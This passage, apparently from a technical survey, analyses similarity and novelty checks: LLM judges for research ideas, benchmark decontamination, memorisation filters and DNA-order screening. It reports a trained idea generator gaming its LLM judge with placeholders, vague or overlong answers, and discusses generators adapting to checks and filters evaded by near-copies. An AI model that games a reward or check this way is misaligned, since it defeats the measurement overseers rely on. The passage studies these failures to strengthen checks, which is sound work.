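Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, avoided rewarding novelty directly because language models are better at recognising similarity than novelty. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model research questions taken from real papers. The model earned a reward of 1 if a larger language model judged that its idea matched the paper's abstract, and 0 otherwise. The papers were newer than the model's training data, so it could not recall them.

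The generator found several ways to earn the reward without a good idea. Some answers were extremely long, some were too vague to be wrong, and some contained only a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge also received the question and the target abstract, so when it saw a placeholder, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and found that it matched the abstract. Salimi and colleagues call this intentional, but training could produce it without intention, because a placeholder that earned a reward once by chance would become more likely with each round.

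They tried more than fifty prompts and several other designs for the judge. They compared these on 177 combinations of question, abstract and generated idea from their training runs, including some in which the generator had exploited the judge. Seven experts labelled each combination by majority vote. The published rates imply that about 55 of the 177 were real matches, and the estimates in the last column are based on that figure.

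| Judge | Precision | Recall | Non-matches rewarded, of about 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 27 |
| Keyword overlap | 0.79 | 0.23 | 3 |
| Checklist of method elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 6 |
| One call to a language model | 0.85 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Staged review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator, all language models | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

The embedding judge rewarded more than a fifth of the ideas that did not match. If the generator's attempts were independent, ten non-matching ideas would receive at least one reward about 92% of the time.

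Salimi and colleagues chose the last design, in which two analysts discuss the match before an evaluator decides. It made no false matches in five runs, but it may still be exploitable. The test had about 122 non-matches, so the true rate of undeserved rewards could still be around 2%. At that rate, 35 tries would have an even chance of producing one. They also used the same 177 cases to choose the judge and to report its precision. Picking the best of many candidates by their scores on one test favours those that scored well by chance, whether the candidates are judges or rewrites.

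The best judge for this purpose would be a poor novelty check. Salimi and colleagues reward matches, so avoiding false matches matters more to them than catching every real one. A novelty reward needs a judge that catches real matches, because each missed match rewards an old idea. The final judge missed 70% of the real matches, and the embedding judge missed 31%. Even with the embedding judge, three independent attempts to restate an old idea would earn at least one novelty reward about two-thirds of the time.

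### Scoring a neutral rewrite

One way to make wording matter less is to rewrite every idea in plain language before scoring it. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that learns to generate ideas to a particular researcher's taste. Two doctoral students and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained one model to predict the ratings, then trained an idea generator to produce ideas that the model would rate highly.

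Before the rating model scores an idea, another model rewrites it. The rewrite removes promotional language and unsupported certainty but is supposed to keep the scientific content. A separate quality judge reads the original idea and deducts points if, for example, it misrepresents earlier work or repackages an existing idea. Neither the rewriting model nor the judge changes during training.

To test the parts of the system, Gu and colleagues trained versions that each lacked one part. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters, then compared ideas from the full system with those from each reduced version on 76 requests.

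| Part removed | Full system preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 | 59% |
| Rating model | 51 of 76 | 67% |
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 | 91% |

The quality judge made the most difference. The benefit of rewriting is uncertain, since 45 wins out of 76 are consistent with a true win rate of about 48% to 70%. The test may also have understated the benefit, because the version trained without rewriting could have learned to write persuasively. If persuasive wording sways Terra, that version had an unfair advantage.

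Other results suggest that the predicted ratings did not fully match the raters' preferences. Training raised the average predicted rating more for Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.13 points) than for Terra (0.57 points). But Haiku preferred its tailored generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1 in 57% of comparisons, and Terra preferred those of its own tailored generator in 61%. This evidence is weak because the rating scales may differ. The doctoral students preferred their tailored ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons.

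TIGER's rewriting resembles the normalisation of computer programs, but it removes persuasion and does not translate unusual terms into standard ones, so an invented name such as "resonance graph" could remain. A similarity check would need a rewriting model that recognises the underlying method, which is already much of the check's task. LigBench partly does this by reducing each idea to its goal, main advance, methods and experiments before any comparison.

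The rewriting model can make mistakes too, such as dropping the one detail that makes an idea new. Gu and colleagues say its ability to preserve content still needs testing. Because every reward depends on the rewriting model's output, a generator could also learn to exploit that model's errors.

### Telling new ideas from disguised ones

Distance rewards may still partly work as intended. Language models often propose obvious combinations of standard parts, and a model that is no longer rewarded for these has to produce something else. LigBench's scores correlated at 0.70 with human judgements of novelty even when they were based on similarity alone, so distance is informative about ordinary ideas.

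MindFlow's results also suggest that systems whose ideas are further from the literature produce more varied ideas. Liu and colleagues ranked six systems by how much each system's ideas differed from one another, and the order was the same as for distance from the literature. However, both measures appear to depend on embeddings, so varied wording could raise both without any variety in the underlying ideas.

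A model can also produce more novel ideas without being rewarded for distance. On 30 open research questions, experts rated the ideas from Salimi and colleagues' trained model 3.43 out of 5 for novelty on average, compared with 2.83 for those from the original model. Part of that gain may come from selection, since the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and chose one as the most novel.

To find out whether a distance reward makes ideas newer, researchers would have to compare the same generator before and after training, on the same questions. The easiest test is to measure similarity to the closest paper using a search engine and an embedding model that were not used in the reward. Most of the improvement should remain if the ideas have become newer, but much of it should disappear if the generator has instead learned which similarities the original embedding model misses. Different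 embedding models miss some of the same similarities, so an improvement that remains could still be partly false.

A second test would be to restate both sets of ideas in standard terminology and score them again. This should remove differences in vocabulary while preserving real differences in method. Researchers should also compare the trained model's ideas with each other, since a generator could stay far from the literature by adding the same unusual component to every answer. Feasibility and relevance scores would show whether it had simply drifted away from the questions.

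The most convincing test also takes the most work. Experts would search for the sources of both sets of ideas without knowing which came from the trained model, much as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in copying from 24% to 40%, they would need about 130 ideas from each version. At an hour or more per idea, that is at least 260 hours of expert work.

No one seems to have published such a comparison for a generator trained on distance. SGI-Bench could start by reporting the two halves of the novelty score separately, which would show whether the judges rated the ideas any higher.

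## Other safeguards that search for known items

Similarity checks also guard against problems that have little to do with authorship or novelty. AI developers search training data for test questions, and coding assistants check their suggestions for published code. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for dangerous sequences. An altered copy can get past any of these searches, but the consequences differ a lot.

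### Test questions in training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring what a model can do. If the questions were in its training data, the model may have memorized the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability. Developers therefore scan the training data for benchmark questions and delete what they find, a step called decontamination. The reference corpus is small because it contains only the benchmarks, but developers have to check billions of training documents against it.

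Most developers look for shared n-grams. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers counted a shared 13-gram as contamination, while GPT-4's counted a shared run of 50 characters. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that n-gram matching was still the most common method because it is simple and works at any scale.

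*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a current version that splits the questions of 208 benchmarks into runs of eight tokens and looks for those runs in every training document. When the software finds one, it extends the match token by token and computes a score that gives rare runs more weight. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, 88,625 in their main count. About 87% of the matches were nearly exact copies, with scores of at least 0.95.

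The deletions covered only the 18 benchmarks for which the developers report results, so anyone who tests the models on one of the others may partly be measuring memorization. The report also states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions. This matters because language models wrote about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main training corpus, and some of that text is rephrased or translated web pages. The scan found no copies of GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, but the corpus could still contain paraphrases of them.

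### Rephrased questions and inflated scores

Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the rephrased version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions share at most four words in a row, so a check that requires eight or more finds no match.

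Yang and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training small models on whole benchmarks that a language model had rephrased. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the model's score on the English original to 80.9%. A coding model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

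These gains were measured under extreme conditions. For MMLU, the models were trained on the rephrased questions 16 times, far more exposure than a few stray copies in a huge corpus would give. The n-gram check failed partly because the rephrasing procedure kept only versions that the check did not catch.

Yang and colleagues found reworded questions in real training data too. A sample of one widely used code collection contained versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21. The training portion of the MATH benchmark contained reworded versions of 79 of its own test problems. For example, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to evade a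 check.

### How much reworded material remains

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They used embeddings to search all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for the examples closest to each question. Language models then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. The researchers found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems they took from the website CodeForces.

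The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-matching pairs in a set that people had labelled. With a hundred or more candidates per problem, an error rate that high would give almost every problem a false match. But a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, and 24% of the CodeForces problems ended up with no match, so the final error rate must have been much lower.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs they had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.57%. These rates probably understate how well the methods work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and presumably removed the pairs that are easiest to catch. The definition of a match is also broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested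 list, a standard programming task. Learning it from another exercise isn't cheating in the usual sense, but it makes a model's score a weaker measure of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

To estimate the effect on scores, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples, replacing 500 of them with four reworded copies each of 125 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Four copies per question matched the rate the team had estimated for a typical MBPP problem. Even on MuSR questions that had no copies in the training data, these models' accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on clean data.

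This looks more like practice than memorisation. The team duplicated 125 questions at once, so MuSR-style problems made up 5% of the training set, while the clean set had none. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to approach such questions. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, reworded copies hardly helped, and one way of rewording them lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The results support the claim that reworded questions can inflate scores at realistic levels, but the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

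Translated questions can have a similar effect. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) added Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions to the training data of four small models. All four then scored higher on the English test. Mistral 7B improved the most, from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B the least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, which supplies the text containing the answer. The study didn't include a model trained on the same number of unrelated Arabic questions, so extra practice may again explain some of the gain.

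Abbas and colleagues also tried two methods for outsiders who can't see the training data. One checks whether a model has memorized the original order of the answer options, and the other looks for words that the model predicts with unusual confidence. The first gave a clear signal for only some of the models, and the second did no better than chance on MMLU. Outsiders may therefore be unable to detect this kind of contamination by questioning the model in English.

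### Searching by meaning and asking a judge

Embeddings can find many reworded questions, but the right threshold varies by subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 would work for abstract algebra but make reworded sociology questions hard to find, while 0.4 would produce many false alarms in algebra. Narrow fields have the same problem. The developers of a cybersecurity model raised their threshold to 0.8 because security texts share so much vocabulary, then had a language model review some of the matches (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025).

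Another approach matches text word by word but accepts similar words as well as identical ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that only this kind of search flagged. Its developers checked all 36 by hand and judged several to be the same content in different words.

The most thorough current method combines a broad search with a language model that judges the results, as Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes using it to check post-training data against 30 benchmarks. N-grams and embeddings produced a shortlist of examples for each test question, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each example would give the model an unfair advantage. It classified about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as serious enough to remove. The developers deleted 20,671 examples, or roughly 0.09% of the data, including mathematics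 problems translated into Chinese, some of which had a new answer derived from the original one.

The developers tested the method on altered questions from the benchmarks GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of altered questions that at least one part of the method matched to their originals.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
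|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Restated in more general terms | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On Terminal-Bench, n-grams alone found 26.3% of all the altered questions, embeddings alone 61.2%, and the judge alone 87.5%. Across both benchmarks, the judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Some of the misses may not matter, because a heavily cut or generalised question may no longer reveal anything about the original.

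The test is probably better evidence about the judge than about the shortlist. Each question had up to about 50 altered versions, but the settings for the real data seem to allow no more than 24 candidates per question, so the test can't have applied that limit in the same way. The real search also covered around 23 million examples, judging by the share deleted, and a reworded question is harder to find among millions.

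The usual reason for not searching by meaning is the amount of computation it requires. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At four bytes per token, 22 trillion tokens would take about 340 times as long, or some 130,000 processor-hours, which is a lot for a check, though a smaller embedding model would need much less. *K2-Horizon*'s developers had already embedded 994 million documents from their training data to retrieve source material for synthetic texts. They could presumably have searched that part of the corpus for reworded test questions with little extra computation.

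### Filters on memorised output

Language models sometimes reproduce training data word for word, including licensed code and personal details. A filter can compare each output with the training data, or with a collection of published work, and block exact matches.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter to see how much it would prevent. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the token would complete an n-gram from the training data, and if so, the model has to choose a different one. The filter stores the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports an n-gram it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a table of every 10-gram that occurred more than once took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

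The filter blocked exact copies, but the models often continued with nearly identical text. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" instead of "and". With a limit of ten tokens, a text can pass even if only one token in ten differs from the original. Nobody had trained the models to do this. When the filter removes the most likely token, the next most likely one often leads back to the same passage.

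GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code, added an optional filter to its Copilot coding assistant in June 2022. The filter blocked suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Ippolito and colleagues found that memorised code could pass this filter after superficial changes in style.

They also found up to twice as many memorised passages in unfiltered output when they counted passages very similar to the training text as well as exact copies. But they warn that their similarity threshold may count some passages that a person wouldn't consider copied, so a filter based on it could produce many false alarms.

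GitHub's current documentation describes much the same check. Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters altogether, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The five-line Java function in the section on code similarity has only about 70 characters without spaces, so a copy would match only if the code around it matched too. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered.

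The main change since 2022 is that Copilot users can choose to see matching code instead of blocking it. Copilot then shows where the code appears and which licence applies, if it finds one. GitHub says that some Copilot products don't support blocking and show references instead. Developers of other AI tools can use the same check through a programming interface that GitHub offers with Microsoft's Azure AI. References help a programmer comply with a licence, but they appear only when the code matches, so they don't help with reworded copies.

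GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code. This figure doesn't measure how often Copilot reproduces existing code with different names or structure.

### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that synthesise DNA compare customers' orders with databases of sequences of concern. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that synthesis is a natural point for a safeguard because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Screening has relied largely on similarity to known sequences. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a 2025 test by Wittmann and colleagues in which existing tools missed some AI-redesigned variants. Wittmann's team worked with four synthesis companies to revise the tools, and detection improved. Researchers and standards groups are now working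 towards screening by predicted function as well as similarity.

### Harms, false alarms and motives

A missed test question makes a model look better than it is. That can mislead customers, regulators and the developers themselves, but anyone can correct the mistake later by testing the model on new questions. A false alarm does little harm, because the developer loses only one training document out of millions. NVIDIA's developers could have deleted ten times as many examples and still lost less than 1% of their post-training data. Most developers could therefore use a much looser threshold than they do. Specialised models are an exception, since a loose threshold might remove much of the useful material on their subject.

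The harm from memorised output depends on what the model has memorised. Copyright generally protects the way something is expressed, so missing a copied passage matters less the further its wording is from the original. Personal details can do harm in any wording, so a filter that looks for exact matches protects them poorly. False alarms are more acceptable in a filter that shows references than in one that blocks suggestions, because they add an unnecessary link instead of removing a helpful suggestion.

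A dangerous DNA order that screening misses could contribute to serious and irreversible harm. False alarms delay legitimate research and take up experts' time, which is a burden for a company with many customers. Sending doubtful orders to a human reviewer still makes sense, given the possible harm.

The motive to evade is clearest in DNA screening, because a malicious customer would want a dangerous order to pass. Someone trying to extract private data from a model would also have a motive to evade. Most users of a coding assistant have no such motive and would rather know if a suggestion is copied.

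Spiesberger and colleagues think that the contamination they found was probably accidental. But a company that wants high benchmark scores runs the check itself and benefits from any contamination the check misses, so it has little incentive to look harder. It can also come to favour contaminated data without intending to. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, compared possible mixtures of training data by their predicted benchmark scores. If one mixture contains more reworded test questions than another, this comparison will tend to favour it, much as training a generator against a similarity score favours copying that the score doesn't detect. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* points out that developers also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model during training, so test questions hidden in the training data can lead them to release a worse version.

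## What a clean result is worth and how to strengthen a check

Suppose a conference receives 100 research proposals, and 20 of them are reworded copies. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* gives two detection rates for literature searches, the lower of which is 51.3%. A check with that rate would flag about ten of the 20 copies. If it raised no false alarms, it would pass the other ten copies and all 80 originals, so about 11% of the proposals with a clean result would be copies. If the check flagged nothing, all 100 proposals would get a clean result, and 20% of them would be copies.

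Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of copies among all items, c the share of copies that the check catches, and f the share of originals that it wrongly flags. The share of copies among the items with a clean result is then

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table applies the formula to checks with no false alarms.

| Catch rate | 5% copies at the start | 20% copies at the start | 50% copies at the start |
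|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 51.3% | 2.5% | 10.9% | 32.7% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The share of submissions that are copies matters about as much as the check's catch rate. A paper that passes a mediocre check at a journal that receives few copies is about as likely to be a copy (2.5%) as one that passes a good check at a journal that receives many (2.4%). Editors usually know neither the share of copies nor the catch rate.

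### Checks that reject too many originals

False alarms also make a clean result less informative, because they remove originals from the items that pass. If a check flags originals at the same rate as copies, a clean result is no evidence that an item is original.

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for seven checks from systems that generate or evaluate research ideas. To make copies, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, four times each. Each check then compared each copy with up to 20 papers, including its source. As originals, they used 400 generated ideas. Researchers later published at least one contribution from each idea, and a model could find none of its contributions in the closest earlier papers.

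The table shows the four checks that came with their own rule for rejecting an idea, and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100 proposals, 20 of which are copies.

| Check | Copies caught | Originals rejected | Copies among clean results | Originals lost, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 22% | 0% | 16% | 0 |
| AI Scientist | 100% | 52% | 0% | 41 |
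| Si and colleagues | 100% | 96% | 0% | 77 |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 3 |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1 |

A clean result from Si and colleagues' check would be very reliable here, but only three of the 80 originals would get one. The same check discarded only about 1% of proposals in the 2024 pipeline. The newer test used a newer model and small collections of papers chosen for their closeness to each idea. A catch rate or false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the combination of check, model and corpus that was tested.

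These rates are also better than an open search would give, because the source was always among the few papers supplied. If a real search found 77% of the sources, which is the higher of the two estimates from Gupta and Pruthi's data, ClaimNov's catch rate would fall to about 74%, and about 6% of its clean results would be copies.

### Catch rates depend on how the copies were made

The check in the 2024 pipeline discarded 1% of the proposals. If it caught 51.3% of copies, only about 2% of the proposals were copies. But Gupta and Pruthi's experts confirmed copying in 24% of the documents they examined, or 15% excluding those Gupta had screened beforehand. The 51.3% is evidently too high for the pipeline's own ideas. It comes from a test on proposals that a model had deliberately rewritten from one paper each, and the search in that test was even narrower than the pipeline's, with at most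 50 papers instead of 100.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found similar differences with news articles. Its check lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in a report and calculates the share that does not appear in an earlier, similar report. If less than 40% is new, it flags the later report as a copy. The check caught 91% of 200 articles that phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had reworded. When the researchers told phi4 to make the copies read like independent reporting, the rate fell to 74%. The check flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source, such as a press release.

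If 20 of 100 reports were copies, the share of copies among clean results would be about 2%, 6% or 17%, depending on the kind of copy. An overseer who took the 2% figure from a brochure and applied it to the third kind would greatly underestimate how many clean results were copies.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. CoI-Agent, for example, rejects an idea and generates another until one passes. If a check catches 97% of copies and a generator gets ten independent tries at each, about 26% of the copies eventually pass. With 20 copies among 100 items, about 6% of the clean results would be copies, compared with less than 1% with one try each. The catch rate should therefore be measured on items produced with the same instructions, number of tries and reward as the items under review.

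### Loose thresholds and large corpora

Lowering the threshold catches more copies, but every document in the corpus is another chance for a false match. If an original item falsely matches any one document with probability q, and the matches are independent, a corpus of n documents flags it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) uses the same formula for irrelevant search results. If q is one in a million and there are a million documents, the result is about 63%.

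Suppose a conference accepts that false-match rate in order to catch 90% of copies. Of its 100 proposals, the check flags 18 copies and about 51 originals, so only about a quarter of the flagged proposals are copies. The other 31 proposals get a clean result, and two of them (6.4%) are copies. If the check had flagged no originals, copies would have made up 2.4% of the clean results.

To keep false alarms at 5% of originals, q, the chance that an original falsely matches any one document, would have to be about one in 20 million for a corpus of a million documents and one in two billion for a corpus of 100 million. The threshold therefore has to get stricter as the corpus grows, which lets more copies through, and a test on a small corpus doesn't show this effect.

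Real matches aren't independent, because papers cluster by topic. If a tenth of the originals belong to a crowded field and have ten false matches each, while the rest have none, the average is still one per original. But the check flags about 10% of the originals instead of 63%, nearly all from the crowded field. The formula can overestimate the problem for the whole corpus and underestimate it for researchers working on popular topics.

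### Matching by meaning in crowded fields

Two independent papers on the same question often differ more in wording than in subject. A check that ignores wording to find disguised copies loses some of the information that distinguishes the two papers.

Metales and colleagues tested this by comparing phi4's rewrites with reports of the same event by other outlets. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of those reports. At those thresholds, five embedding models caught 46% to 75% of the rewrites, while comparing names and figures caught 91%. Comparing names, figures and quotations at the method's original threshold wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had independently classified as separate reporting.

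The embedding models' false-alarm problem may be worse than this suggests, because the researchers chose the comparison reports automatically, and 21 in a sample of 40 were about a different event. The comparison of names also had an advantage, because phi4 had been told to keep every name and number. A rewritten research idea may have new names for everything, as the "resonance graph" did.

An embedding search can also return documents that have nothing to do with the query. Reimers and Gurevych added 100 million strings of random letters to a collection of real passages. For 7% to 8.5% of queries, their embedding models of the best size ranked at least one of these strings above the right passage, which BM25 never did. The embeddings occupy only a small part of the available space, so the error rate was far higher than it would be if they were spread evenly. These models are old, but the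 experiment shows why a corpus on varied subjects can still be crowded for an embedding model.

### What the limit on single-vector embeddings proves

Weller and colleagues proved in 2025 that an embedding with too few dimensions can't return every set of k documents with a given gap between the set and all other documents. They say the theorem doesn't predict which sets will fail. It also doesn't cover searches that allow some mistakes or systems that store several vectors per document.

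Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, studied how large the gap can be. For sets of k documents in a large corpus, the margin, which is half the gap, can be at most about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the embedding has. For sets of a thousand this is 0.016, so the margin of 0.1 assumed for the 3,296 dimensions quoted earlier is unattainable. A nearly optimal margin needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of documents in the corpus. Going from a million documents to a billion raises log n by only half. The paper doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so a developer can't use the result to choose the number of dimensions, but the result does show that a large corpus alone doesn't rule out small embeddings.

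Embedding models do badly on simple tests. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading models struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. Too few dimensions can't be the only cause. In a version with only 46 profiles, an optimiser that could set the vectors freely was able to match queries to the right profiles in 12 dimensions, but real models with thousands of dimensions still failed.

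Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. A query vector that retrieves most of the relevant documents usually exists, but the trained model doesn't find it. When they kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated the best vector for each query directly, recall exceeded 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained models rarely reached 50%.

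More training on similar questions helped little. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the documents that answer them, two models reached 96% and 98% recall on their training questions but 15% and 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a case in which a small network could encode every query perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn that encoding.

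Copied prose is an easier query than a BRIGHT question because it usually resembles its source. A disguised research idea may be more like a BRIGHT question. Developers who want to find such ideas would probably gain more from a different kind of search than from a larger embedding.

One option is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token and matches every query token with the closest token in the document. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank all the right documents first, while multi-vector embeddings can stay much smaller. In Wikum and colleagues' test on the profiles, a trained multi-vector model had a recall of 99.8% on new queries, against 6.8% for a single-vector model. But multi-vector models need more storage, since a 200-token abstract takes 200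 vectors instead of one.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Loss it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word search and embeddings together | The search doesn't return the source | Slower searches and more candidates to compare |
| Queries by passage or claim | One source crowds out the others | Many searches for each item |
| Closest match instead of the average | Unrelated papers dilute a near-copy | More false alarms in crowded fields |
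| Reviewers told to look for a source | Software and unsuspecting readers miss the match | Often an hour or more of expert time per item |
| Records of how the item was made | Nobody searches for the right source | Logs have to be complete and trustworthy |
| Comparison of function or data | New wording hides the same content | Independent work may match too |
| Separate checks for training and review | The generator adapts to the check | A second check to build and maintain |

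A check is stronger when it uses several kinds of search, because word search and embeddings fail on different items. When Weller and colleagues replaced the interests in the 46 profiles with synonyms, the score of BM25, a word-search method, fell by more than 89%, and that of a leading embedding model fell by 39%. The winning team in Greiner-Petter and colleagues' 2026 competition combined word search with embeddings.

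How long a search takes depends on the software. In *As We May Search* (2026), a BM25 search of a million documents took 0.85 seconds and an embedding search took 0.04 seconds. At that speed, running both searches for each sentence of a 300-sentence paper would take about four and a half minutes. Commercial search engines are probably faster.

A search can also miss documents that the embedding model has placed correctly, because most large systems use an approximate search that examines only part of the index. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), the share of test questions with the right passage in the first five results fell from 100% to 95% when the index grew from about 20,000 to 73,000 passages. A broader search raised it to 99%. Broadening the search needs no new model, so it is sensible to try early.

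Searching for each of a proposal's claims separately can reduce false rejections. ClaimNov extracts one to four claims from a proposal, looks for earlier papers that cover each one, and gives the matches to a language model, which judges whether the proposal is original. When the model was given only the most similar abstracts, it rejected 11.8% of the original ideas. When it was given the matched claims, it rejected 1.5% and still caught 367 of the 380 copies, down from 373.

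The rule for combining the claims matters a lot. A version that rejected a proposal whenever earlier work covered any central claim caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the originals, since most good research includes something old.

Extracting claims from a text can also make its source harder to find. Liu and colleagues inserted one contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 original ideas. ClaimNov correctly passed 91 of them but ranked the earlier paper first for only 25, often because it had missed the inserted claim or merged it with another. BM25, searching with the whole proposal, ranked the right paper first for 74. Splitting a text into sentences avoids this problem because it leaves nothing out. A sensible design would search with the original text and use the extracted claims for the verdict.

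Checking a paper against its closest match can reveal a near-copy that an average, or a measure of how many similar papers surround it, might hide. Liu and Zhai tested whether metrics give a paper a lower novelty score when one stored paper contains all its claims than when the claims are spread over several. Yin's closest-match metric did so for 69% of papers, but the density metric, RND, did so for only 7%.

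Since the source may not be the nearest paper, a check should compare the idea separately with each paper that the search returns.

**Suspicious reviewers.** The experts who rated novelty in Si and colleagues' study did not notice the source of the "resonance graph" proposal, but Gupta and Pruthi's expert found it. An overseer who uses suspicious reviewers should mix in human-written proposals to measure how often they raise false alarms.

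Software can prepare the evidence for such reviewers. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a step that looks for overlapping passages of at least 30 words, confirms that each quoted passage appears in the full text of its paper, and leaves the judgement to the reader. That prevents invented quotations and saves reading time.

**Records.** A log of the papers a generator read would let the check compare the item with each of them instead of searching for its source. If the check then recognised 88.8% of copies, as one model did when it had the source, 2.7% of the clean results in the opening example would be copies, instead of 10.9%. The log can't list what the generator remembers from training. Asking the generator might recover some of that, since GPT-4o identified 32.7% of the disguised papers from memory. But GPT-4o had written the disguises itself, and the other model identified only 1.3%.

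Automated judges don't always use records well. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, each supported by three identical news reports. Phi4 accepted 90% of these claims, and still accepted 82% when a note explained that all three reports were reprints of one story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero, but it also rejected every true claim that came with the note. It had accepted about two thirds of claims from a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, and a novelty judge might react the same way to an honest list of sources.

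**Function and data.** Comparing names and figures worked well on reworded news, and comparing the exposure, outcome and population would find a duplicate NHANES paper however it was worded. As with normalised programs, a match justifies a closer look but does not prove copying.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a check like ClaimNov could reward research agents during training. Its claim-by-claim judgements would be a better reward than distance from a few papers. But its 97% catch rate would no longer apply to a generator trained with that reward, so the developer would need a separate check to find out whether that generator's ideas were new.

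That second check should have as little as possible in common with the first, and it must not be used to decide which version of the generator to keep. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much protection this separation provides. It is still worthwhile, because without it the only evidence of novelty is the score that the generator learned to raise.

### Auditing a check with planted copies

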